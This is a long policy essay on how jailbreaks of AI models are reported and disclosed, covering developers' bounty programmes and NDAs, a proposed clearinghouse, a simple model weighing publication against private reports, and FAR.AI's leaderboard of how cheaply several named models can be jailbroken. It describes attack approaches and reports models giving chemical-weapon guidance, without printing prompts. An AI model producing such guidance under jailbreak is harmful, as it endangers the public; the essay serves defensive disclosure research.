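| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | more than $14,200 |

SpaceXAI doesn't belong to the Forum, but Google does. Sixteen months after the agreement, Google's model was still vulnerable to combinations of public techniques that two other members could stop. Google may have had the other members' defences but given them a low priority, or it may have judged that they would block too many harmless requests. Either way, it probably didn't lack information. A clearinghouse can inform companies about a jailbreak, but it can't by itself make them treat it as a priority.

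### If nobody can fix the jailbreak

An embargo gives a company time to fix a flaw, so it seems pointless if no fix is possible. Longpre and colleagues concede that software disclosure practices fit AI imperfectly, because a model doesn't have clearly separate secure and insecure states.

FAR.AI's results suggest that a determined developer can block many attacks, but they cover only low-effort combinations of known techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, so a model that withstands FAR.AI's attacks can still fail against skilled testers with privileged access. For most reported jailbreaks, then, a company can probably make the attack much harder but not impossible.

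That is enough to justify an embargo if few other jailbreaks work. An embargo does little for a model with 448 working jailbreaks, because attackers who don't know about one can use the others. The public would gain more from learning soon how many there are than from 45 days of silence about a single prompt. For a downloadable model, an embargo mainly gives companies that host the model time to add their own classifiers.

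The clearinghouse can also count the embargo from the date of notice instead of waiting for a fix. On day 50, it publishes an account of what happened, even if the companies haven't fixed the jailbreak. It can do this because the account leaves out the prompt. But if no fix ever holds, the prompt has to stay secret indefinitely, much as it does under today's NDAs. The public would then learn only that the jailbreak exists, how serious it is and how long each company has known. That is still a large improvement for anyone trying to judge a company's safety claims, though it is less openness than many jailbreakers want.

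### Whether a clearinghouse would be a target

A clearinghouse might hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models before any of them had a fix. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk. FLARE-AI avoids it by not keeping reports on a central server, but the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose couldn't do the same, because it would need the prompts for grading and retesting, and they also want it to host shared data for training classifiers.

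Companies already store jailbreaks that testers send them, so the risk of theft isn't entirely new. But a thief who broke into the clearinghouse might get the jailbreaks reported to every company, not just one. The clearinghouse could limit the loss by deleting harmful answers once a specialist had graded them, and by keeping prompts on computers with no internet connection.

Each recipient of a notice could also leak it. Suppose, for illustration, that every organisation has an independent 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak during the embargo. The chance of a leak is then about 6% with three recipients and about 18% with ten. This is a reason to find out which models a jailbreak affects before notifying anyone, and to send only the severity grade to government bodies that won't test the jailbreak.

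### Whether finders should prove who they are

Advocates of coordinated disclosure disagree about identity checks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak. Longpre and Appel want companies to accept anonymous reports, and FLARE-AI doesn't ask for a name. Three of the 12 existing systems in the survey allow anonymity.

Checks would keep out some of the people most likely to have something to report. Pliny and many other jailbreakers use pseudonyms. Others may live in countries where testing a foreign company's system could get them into legal trouble, or may have broken a company's terms of service to find the flaw. If the clearinghouse turns them away, they can still post the jailbreak on X.

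Checking who sends a report has no clear protective benefit. Someone who submits a jailbreak already has it, so refusing the report doesn't make that person less dangerous, and it keeps the company from learning about the jailbreak. There are better reasons to check people who want something in return. A clearinghouse needs to know whom it is paying, for example, and shouldn't show strangers other people's unfixed jailbreaks. It could accept anonymous reports and ask for identification only from finders who want a bounty or access to shared material. It would probably get more worthless reports, but the tester who runs each prompt would discard most of them quickly.

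### Companies that don't take part

All of these plans are voluntary for companies. Even for ordinary software flaws, a well-run process can end in disagreement. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about security research, describes how the security company Wiz reported one flaw to the makers of six AI programming tools. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, although it had added relevant warnings nine days before Wiz's report. Augment and Windsurf were still working on it when the newsletter appeared in July. A coordinator for jailbreaks could expect at least as much disagreement, since companies differ on whether a jailbreak is a flaw.

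Industry representatives may also prefer the channels they have. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified to a subcommittee of the US Congress in June 2026. In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he advised policymakers to strengthen existing ways of sharing information instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster. He has a point about speed, but he runs one of those channels, and it answers to its members. He also asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell one another under antitrust law. Uncertainty about this could make companies hesitate to join a clearinghouse even if they like the idea.

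A government could set up a clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. An executive order of June 2026 gave the US Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", but that one is for flaws in the software that critical infrastructure relies on, not for jailbreaks. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne warned that it could end up collecting information and holding meetings without getting anything fixed, according to *Policy Pulse*. HackerOne sells disclosure services, but her warning also applies to a jailbreak clearinghouse that grades reports and can't get a company to act on them.

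If a company ignores a jailbreak report, the person who sent it can still say so publicly. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Ten months later, he and Gleave named the company in their essay and described the kind of harm, but left out the prompt.

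## How developers receive reports, and why some limit disclosure

Barton-Cooper could tell that story because he had not signed an agreement. If he had sent a similar jailbreak to OpenAI's bounty programme, he would have needed OpenAI's permission to describe it or the company's response. Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak today mostly has to choose between a paid programme that requires a contract and a mailbox or feedback button where the developer promises very little.

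### The biology bounties

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a permanent bounty for universal jailbreaks. Both companies now judge a jailbreak by the model's answers to questions about biology, although people often describe the bounties as covering CBRN weapons in general. Anthropic set that scope in its March 2026 terms. OpenAI (2026) made its temporary biology bounty a permanent private programme on 9 July, starting with GPT-5.6.

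Earlier rounds covered more subjects and paid less. Anthropic began by offering up to $15,000 in the summer of 2024 for jailbreaks involving CBRN weapons or cybersecurity. Anthropic (2025) raised this to $25,000 the following May and dropped cybersecurity. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 that July for one prompt that got answers to ten questions on biology and chemistry. Anthropic now pays up to $35,000, and OpenAI pays $50,000. Jailbreaks have probably become harder to find, which would fit FAR.AI's failure to find one in either company's model for $14,200. The companies may also have raised their offers because they had too few good applicants.

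Both companies choose who takes part. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. For the GPT-5.5 round, it also invited people from a vetted list of biology testers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Anthropic accepts applications at any time and runs its programme through HackerOne. It gives accepted testers the harmful questions and free use of a copy of its latest model with the classifiers switched on. This permission is itself valuable because probing a model for bioweapons advice from an ordinary account breaks the developer's rules.

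In the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt, in a fresh chat, got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI could choose to pay a smaller sum, or nothing, for a prompt that worked on four. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are, and it alone decides whether they contain enough harmful information to count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a company that advertises its models' resistance to attack has a reason to grade submissions low. Because the testers have signed NDAs, those who feel cheated can't warn one another as they normally would.

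### The case for keeping findings secret

Anyone who reads a jailbreak prompt can use it. If the prompt gets a model to help with a biological weapon, a single reader could be enough to cause a disaster, and nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

Anthropic's ban on disclosure covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. There is a good safety reason for this, though it looks like an attempt to protect the company's reputation. A fix may block the reported wording but miss a close variant, as Pliny found when he revived his old prompts with small changes. A prompt that no longer works on Claude may also still work on another company's model. Because nobody can say when publishing becomes safe, a cautious company might reasonably never allow it.

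The test questions need protecting for other reasons. A list of the requests a biosecurity expert most wants a model to refuse is useful to someone planning an attack. Publishing it would also spoil the test, because people could tune a prompt to those five questions and win the money without finding a universal jailbreak.

Payment is also part of the case for secrecy. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that people may sell jailbreaks on a black market if developers offer no legitimate, well-paid alternative. A criminal buyer would also want the jailbreak kept secret, but someone who accepts $50,000 from OpenAI and agrees to stay silent has at least given the prompt to people who will try to block it. Applying to OpenAI's program is also voluntary.

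### What the NDAs hide besides the prompt

These reasons support hiding the prompt, the model's answers and the questions, but the NDAs restrict much more. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and a finding would include the fact that the model failed. Anthropic lets testers reveal that the programme exists and that they were chosen for it, but they may not describe the classifiers or models they tested, or name other testers. Anthropic reserves the right to publish whatever they submit, indefinitely.

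Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak in March and the company blocks it in November. A hospital or government deciding whether to rely on the model would want to know that the fix took eight months. The dates are almost useless to an attacker once the fix is in place, but the tester can't reveal them without permission.

A company could defend the broader ban as simpler to enforce, because under a narrower one testers will disagree about how much a general description gives away, and staff would have to check each draft. The extra work would be real but modest for a programme with a small group of vetted members. The narrower NDA that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would require roughly this amount of checking.

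They also quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She asked why people would agree to stay silent just to tell an organization "what's wrong with them", perhaps without pay. Commenters on Hacker News complained that testers in the GPT-5.5 round would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One said the subject closely matched their interests but the NDA was "a lot to ask". Such comments show that the terms put off some capable people, but not how many, since people who were content with the terms had less reason to comment.

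The restriction on warning other developers is the hardest part to defend. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encourages people who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company separately. In the May 2026 terms of its public security bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other organisations' services. But a tester in the biology bounty needs Anthropic's express consent to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme. If the same prompt works on Gemini, the tester has to ask Anthropic before telling Google. Anthropic might well agree within a day, but it could also be slow or refuse, and the danger of a working prompt is a reason to tell Google sooner.

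### Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5

After the US government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, on terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as much more open than usual. Researchers sign no NDA, may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for submissions.

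A finder who has a jailbreak for Claude therefore faces different rules depending on its subject.

| | Biology bounty | Fable 5 cyber programme | Other jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Anyone | Anyone, by email |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None | None offered |
| Publication by the finder | Only with Anthropic's consent | After agreeing the timing | No specific terms |
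| Telling other developers | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed | No specific terms |

Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty, but the same terms give an email address for reporting them and ask for enough detail to reproduce the problem. This qualifies Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to disclose a CBRN jailbreak safely to a developer. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats found on public forums, so the reporter needn't have created the jailbreak.

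It is less clear whether using that address is legally safe. Anthropic promises in those terms not to sue people who research vulnerabilities in good faith and within the rules. But jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope, so a careful lawyer might not want to rely on the promise to cover them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise the same worry about developers in general.

They think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of outside pressure. The timing supports this, since Anthropic opened the programme after losing the right to sell its best model for part of a summer. But cyber and biological jailbreaks also differ. Security researchers expect to publish, and would probably have ignored a programme that forbade it. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in software, the maker can usually fix it, whereas no one can quickly protect people against a new disease.

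However, cyber jailbreaks are no harder to copy than biological ones, and Anthropic accepts that people will eventually publish the cyber ones. So the danger of a working prompt can't by itself justify permanent silence. The justification for the biology NDA has to be that a failed fix could do much more harm in biology, which is a good reason to keep the prompt secret but a poor reason to withhold the dates.

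"Coordinated" publication also depends on the company's cooperation. In its public security bounty, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives written permission. It sets no deadline after which they can publish without a reply.

### What OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts

OpenAI pays for reports of biological jailbreaks and rejects most other jailbreak reports. On 25 March 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could do real harm but aren't conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Much of the program covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as browsing the web or handling email. Testers can report a prompt injection that hijacks another person's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half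 the time. They can also report an OpenAI agent that does forbidden things on the company's website at scale, or that could plausibly cause other material harm.

OpenAI also wants reports of leaks of its proprietary information, including information about how its models reason, and of ways to evade account bans or checks against automated use. Flaws that give someone unauthorized access to data or features belong in the separate Security Bug Bounty, and staff may move reports between the two programs.

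Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI gives the examples of making a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily find. Few people would want the company to pay for these, but the exclusion also covers much more serious jailbreaks. A prompt that gets ChatGPT to explain how to make a nerve agent would qualify for the biology bounty only if it also worked on the biology questions. A universal jailbreak might do that, but a narrower one probably wouldn't.

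OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that offers a direct path to "user harm" and has a discrete fix. A nerve-agent jailbreak fits this awkwardly, because it endangers people other than the user. In an older version of its security bounty on Bugcrowd, OpenAI also wrote that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and it directed people to a form instead.

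### Google's case against jailbreak bounties

Google has given the longest defense of this view. It began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received over 140 reports in the first year and paid more than $50,000. About one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. Google excluded jailbreaks, though it acknowledged that they do real harm and that researchers kept asking it to include them.

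A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, and Google also had trouble deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. A bug bounty normally pays the first person to report a flaw. If two people submit prompts that share an idea but few words, paying both would encourage people to keep submitting rewordings of each other's work, while paying only the first might deny a reward to someone who found a separate weakness. Google added that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case paying for them one at a time would never uncover them all.

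Jailbreaks are also hard to reproduce. Google's staff may try a reported prompt, see a refusal, and not know whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the prompt works about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, a tester who ran the prompt 100 times would still have a 37% chance of never seeing it work, and would need about 300 tries to reduce that chance to 5%. If an attack works half the time, five tries reduce the chance of missing it to 3%, which may be one reason for OpenAI's threshold. Software can run extra tries with little effort, but somebody still has to judge the answers.

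Google replaced these rules with a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025 and again excluded jailbreaks. Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explained in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that people should report harmful content through the feedback buttons in each product. The buttons record details such as the model version, which safety staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". Google told reporters that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for content problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The top reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in one of Google's main products.

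Google also maintains that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave think some fixes can be quick. The Fable 5 case gives the second view some support. Anthropic says it reviewed Amazon's bypass with Amazon and the US government for about two weeks and trained a classifier to stop it. But Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry, and the bypass was narrow. Google is probably right that training a model to resist jailbreaks in general takes years, but it could still block the ones people report in the meantime.

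The biology bounties also address some of Google's practical objections. Graders can use a fixed set of dangerous questions to judge a jailbreak's impact, and requiring one prompt to get the model to answer all of them excludes most of the many small variations. It is still difficult to tell whether a jailbreak is new. The questions also have to stay secret, so a company using this design would need a confidentiality agreement, though not necessarily one as broad as OpenAI's.

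Google lets people publish the bugs they report, a policy it describes as "we buy bugs, not silence". It asks for reasonable notice before publication and helps researchers correct their drafts. It enforces the notice by withholding the reward from people who publish too early. Google doesn't pay rewards for jailbreaks, so it gives up its main way of persuading people who find one in Gemini to wait before publishing.

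The feedback buttons are a poor substitute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could use them to mark an answer as offensive or unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and could not track their report. A separate form for unlawful content warns that Google may take no action. The buttons suit someone who has received one disturbing answer, but they leave no room to explain that a universal jailbreak works on hundreds of other questions.

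In 2024 Google said it would give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to grade them and recognise duplicates. The rules it published a year later still excluded jailbreaks.

### The policies of 264 companies

Other companies give similar reasons. Piao and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh chose 264 companies from lists of AI products in nine categories, published by the market research firm Gartner. They searched each company's website, the main bounty platforms and the files in which websites list their security contacts for a way to report flaws. They found none for 96 of the companies, and collected 168 policies from the rest.

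They then studied the 48 policies that mention AI flaws, dividing the relevant text into 422 passages and labelling each by topic. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, scoring 0.816 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also used archived web pages to trace 205 changes to the policies between 2018 and 2025.

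They sorted the companies into three groups.

| Group | Companies | Approach | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Explain how to report AI flaws and which ones count | Google, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI |
| Silent | 115 | Take security reports, but don't mention AI flaws in their own policies | Cursor, Samsung, Zoom |
| Restrictive | 103 | Have no reporting channel (96) or refuse AI reports (7) | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

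The group names can be misleading. The "proactive" companies include Google, which excludes jailbreaks, and eight that accept AI reports only through a separate channel with no reward. OpenAI was one of the eight, but the study predates its Safety Bug Bounty. Most "restrictive" companies publish no address for reports rather than refusing them, and many are probably young firms that haven't set one up yet. A silent company may also accept AI reports in practice. Cursor, for example, fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection, although its policy didn't mention such attacks.

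Only eleven of the companies mention jailbreaks, too few to support a percentage for the industry. When companies explained why they excluded AI flaws of any kind, eight said there was no demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said they couldn't reproduce the problem, and four accepted the risk as low. The least common reason, given by two companies, was that they couldn't patch the problem, though this objection gets the most attention in the debate over jailbreaks.

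Companies whose policies mention AI flaws tend to promise researchers better treatment. About two thirds of these policies include a safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others, and about two thirds specify a response time, compared with 31%. These policies are also more complete in general, so the difference may be due more to the size of the companies' security teams than to their views about AI.

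Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents involving companies in the sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of all the companies accept reports of such problems. The incidents came largely from news coverage, which is more likely to include embarrassing chatbot responses than security flaws that were quietly fixed. The researchers recommend that companies at least track offensive content and let outsiders study the data, but they don't conclude that bounties should cover it.

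A policy also doesn't show what a company does with the reports it gets. The researchers couldn't see private bounties or internal testing, and they didn't send anyone a report to see who would answer.

### The unanswered email to SpaceXAI

Meta and SpaceXAI have published less about their reasons than Google has. Meta pays for reports of security bugs in its own products. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes Meta's programmes as limited to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data. SpaceXAI excludes model problems from its bounty and directs them to a safety mailbox. Its security contact file, which it published under its former name, xAI, with an expiry date of 7 June 2026, lists jailbreaks among the subjects to send to that mailbox. On xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company promises to "take every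 report seriously."

Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply from this mailbox. He says his email contained screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including the redacted chemical-weapon guidance.

The essay gives only one side's account, with no response from the company. He and Gleave don't mention whether the email included the prompt. If it contained only redacted screenshots, staff couldn't have reproduced the problem without asking him for more detail, though a serious safety team would have asked. Somebody may also have read the email and blocked the jailbreak without telling him. FAR.AI's later test of Grok 4.5 suggests that the company's guardrails stayed weak, but it doesn't show what happened to this report.

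The account's main point is still credible because Barton-Cooper made, under his own name, a specific claim that SpaceXAI could refute by producing a reply. By comparison, Anthropic promises in its public security bounty to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days. One unanswered email doesn't establish how SpaceXAI treats reports in general, but it shows that a company can name a channel for jailbreak reports and still leave a finder not knowing whether anyone reads them.

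### Whether companies fear creating evidence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that such silence may come from fear of lawsuits as well as from understaffed or disorganised safety teams. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and it is easier to prove against a company that knew of a danger. If someone poisons a crowd with help from a jailbroken model, the victims' lawyers could use an email in which an employee called the jailbreak serious as evidence that the company knew.

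As evidence that companies worry about liability, the two men cite SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused with frontier AI. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 but withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start. OpenAI's testimony shows that at least one developer wanted protection from very large claims, but it is much weaker evidence about jailbreak reports, because OpenAI is also one of the two companies that pay people to send them.

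Fear of liability is also a poor explanation for an unanswered email. The automated reply proves that the message arrived, so a plaintiff could use it to argue that the company was warned about chemical weapons and did nothing. That would probably look worse in court than a prompt investigation and a partial fix. A company that wanted to avoid such warnings would do better not to publish an address.

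The theory fits better with what happens after a report arrives. Ignoring the email leaves a record of receipt but avoids a written assessment in which the company's own experts confirm the danger, so a lawyer might prefer to ignore it, at least until someone gets hurt. Fear of lawsuits could also help explain broad NDAs, since a plaintiff who doesn't know that a tester reported a jailbreak won't know to ask for the records. The Frontier Model Forum has acknowledged that companies withhold information from one another partly for fear of lawsuits, and the same fear probably has some effect on what they tell the public.

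Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no internal message or testimony from a former employee to show that a company ignored a jailbreak report for this reason. Without such evidence, an overworked team or a mailbox full of trivial complaints explains the silence at least as well. Whether or not companies act on this incentive, a law could remove much of it, for example by treating prompt investigation of a report as evidence of reasonable care.

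## Whether publishing a jailbreak helps attackers more than defenders

A company that keeps jailbreaks secret because it fears lawsuits may still be right that publishing the working methods would help criminals. Whether it is right depends on how many attackers already have the method, how soon the developer blocks it, how much the model's answers help someone who means harm, and whether the method also works on other models.

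### A simple model

The numbers in this illustrative model are invented. Suppose 100 people would use a jailbreak to do harm if they had it. Let p be the share who have it anyway, because they found it themselves or got it from someone else. Let A be the number of days the developer takes to block the jailbreak if the finder publishes it, and B the number if the finder reports it privately.

If the finder publishes, all 100 people can use the method for A days, which makes 100 × A days of possible attacks. If the finder reports it privately, only the share p can use it, but they have B days, which makes 100 × p × B. Publishing therefore does less harm when

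A < p × B

Suppose p is 0.2 and the developer blocks published jailbreaks within 3 days. Publishing then does less harm than a private report that takes 30 days to produce a fix, because 3 is less than 0.2 × 30 = 6, but more harm than one that takes 10 days, because 3 is more than 0.2 × 10 = 2.

Publishing is better than reporting privately only if the private fix takes more than 1/p times as long, where p is the share of attackers who already have the method. That means more than five times as long if a fifth of attackers have it, and more than a hundred times if one in a hundred do. Two people who care equally about preventing harm can therefore disagree about publication because one thinks attackers find every jailbreak themselves and companies ignore private reports, while the other thinks most attackers are amateurs and companies usually respond.

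The formula doesn't include how much the model helps attackers, because that amount multiplies both sides equally. It does determine how much is at stake, so publishing the method harms nobody if the answers are useless to attackers.

### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is jailbreaks that the developer never fixes. Publishing one gives it to all 100 people for as long as the model is in use, while keeping it secret leaves it with the share p. In that case, publishing does at least as much harm as secrecy, though the difference may be small.

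The opposite case is a company that ignores private reports but would act on a public post. In that case B is unlimited and A is not, so publishing is better even if very few attackers have the method. SpaceXAI may be such a company, but nobody knows whether a post on X would have got Barton-Cooper's jailbreak fixed. The model also leaves out the middle course he took, naming the company but withholding the prompt.

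The model also assumes that harm grows with the number of days. This is roughly true of a criminal who needs the AI's help every day for weeks, but not of someone who can get the one answer they need in an afternoon. If all 100 people need only one answer, publishing lets all of them get it before the fix arrives, while a private report leaves 20 of them able to get it, so the private report does less harm whatever A and B are. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that fixing jailbreaks quickly works best when each failure does little damage. Few real cases are this extreme, because people building weapons tend to have follow-up questions, but biology is probably closer to it than fraud is.

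On the other hand, methods spread more slowly than in the model, because most would-be attackers won't see a post on the day it appears. If only half of them had the method before the fix, publishing in the second example would count for 1.5 instead of 3, which is better than the private report's 2.

If the method works on several companies' models, an attacker can use the model from whichever company is slowest to fix it. Suppose one company blocks a published jailbreak in 3 days and another takes 60. For an attacker who is happy with either model, A is 60. If p is 0.2, publishing is better for defenders only if private reports would have taken more than 300 days to get the jailbreak fixed.

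### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

Nobody can observe p directly, but researchers can measure how hard it is to find a working jailbreak without being given one. The best evidence comes from FAR.AI's July 2026 tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes their design in full.

The researchers' 67 techniques came mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and can be combined in hundreds of millions of ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500 by hand. The researchers also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

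Trying every attack with every request on every model would have cost too much, so the researchers screened the attacks in three rounds. To advance, an attack had to work on at least half of 8 requests in an area in the first round, and on at least half of 24 new ones in the second. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of all 72 requests in the third.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
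|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

FAR.AI based its cost estimates on the random attacks: about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for the other two. The last figure is a statistical lower bound calculated from the number of failed attacks, so the true cost could be far higher. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

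About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one area, so someone who tried 50 of them would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one such attack. On Gemini, the chance would have been about 60%. The red teamer's experience made a large difference, since 77% of the hand-built attacks were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini.

Timm and colleagues used software to grade the answers. When they checked it against human judgements of 600 answers, it had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes, so the counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. They did not test whether the instructions the models gave were correct or would have helped anyone. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more to run but can work better against strong guardrails like those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

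### Secrecy for weak and strong guardrails

An attacker who lacks one particular prompt but has another that works as well effectively has the method. On that reading, p is close to 1 for anyone willing to search for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5, so hiding one prompt from them achieves little.

But p may still be low among people who only copy. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, claims a person could find the building blocks of some of these attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. Combining them into something that works on most requests takes more skill, or software like FAR.AI's. A ready-made prompt posted on X would save people who copy it that work, even when the guardrails are weak.

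FAR.AI published the number of jailbreaks it found and the cost of finding them, but left out the details that would help an attacker. It had already sent the full version to the affected companies, and it offers that version to governments and established researchers on request.

Guardrails can be strong in one area and weak in another. Ten of the hand-built attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5's guardrails against cyberattacks were so weak that the estimated cost of breaking them fell to $24. Someone who found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would therefore have good reason to keep the method secret, while someone with a cyber jailbreak would have much less.

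Secrecy matters most for the strongest guardrails, because few attackers can get past them unaided. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that every system his team had tested could be jailbroken, but that for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) also gives 5 hours for biological misuse, against 10 minutes for other harmful content. Seven hours of expert work would hardly slow a government's hackers, but it would be a serious obstacle for a frightened or angry amateur. A single value of p doesn't reflect this difference, and the people who can get past a guardrail only after a jailbreak is published are mostly amateurs.

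An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok instead. If Grok gives an equally good answer, keeping a Claude jailbreak secret protects nobody from that attacker. Secrecy prevents only harm that the attacker couldn't do with a less guarded model, which may be large if the better-guarded model is much more capable.

### How completely a developer can block a jailbreak

An experiment by Peng and colleagues supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few. The researchers tested six jailbreak strategies on three models, each protected by a separate classifier. They gave the defence one successful example of each strategy. Another AI model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers trained the classifier on them.

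Afterwards the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions that the classifier had never seen succeeded 93.6% less often. The classifier refused harmless requests only slightly more than before. Most of the drop in successful attacks came from the imitations. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% when the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% when they added the imitations.

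These were 2024 models, and the simulated attackers didn't know how the defence worked. Still, the difference between 99.6% and 93.6% is enough to change the answer in the first invented example, where publishing won by 3 against 6. That calculation assumed a fix ends the danger. Suppose instead that the method stays useful for 100 days and a fix only reduces its success rate. Publication then leaves all 100 people with the weakened method for the remaining 97 days, while a private report leaves only 20 people with it for the remaining 70.

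Publishing is still better than reporting privately if 0.4% of the original success rate survives the fix, since it scores about 3.4 and the private report 6.1 (lower is better). But if 6.4% survives, as with Peng and colleagues' altered versions, publishing is worse, at 9.2 to the private report's 6.9. The 6.4% figure is more realistic because attackers do alter prompts that stop working, as Pliny did with his own.

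There is some basis for choosing 100 days. F5, a company that sells security products, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that downloadable models are on average four months behind the best closed ones. An attacker who waits that long may be able to download a model of similar general ability and remove its refusals, which would make the old jailbreak much less useful.

Developers seem to block prompts that become well known. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly for this reason, so they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. These worked on two models, which suggests that an idea can remain dangerous long after developers block the well-known prompt that used it.

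Fixes also hold up better against unchanging prompts than against attacks that adapt. In *aiXamine* (2026), a set of tests covering slightly older models, Gemini 3 scored 95 out of 100 for resisting direct jailbreaks but only 20 against an attack that keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the model's replies. Grok 4.1 scored 99 and 38. Claude 4.5 did well on both, with 99.5 and 96. Publishing a program that runs such an attack could therefore do more lasting harm than publishing a prompt it produced.

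### How fast fixes come

Neither Peng and colleagues nor FAR.AI measured how many days a company takes to fix a reported jailbreak, and the known cases give only scattered dates. Anthropic spent about two weeks on Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, but that is a poor guide to either A or B, because Amazon didn't publish the method and Anthropic was under unusual pressure to act.

Old posts help developers keep up with new jailbreaks. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dating from February to December 2023, using archived copies of Jailbreak Chat and other sources. A detector they trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week, using its own past judgements as the correct answers, it missed 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly flagged 0.1%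 of harmless requests.

This worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, as people adopted and adapted what others had shared. Retraining was less good at catching completely new kinds of attack, and Piet and colleagues assumed that nobody was designing prompts to evade their detector. The collection also shows that publishing jailbreaks can help defenders, though delayed publication would have helped these researchers nearly as much.

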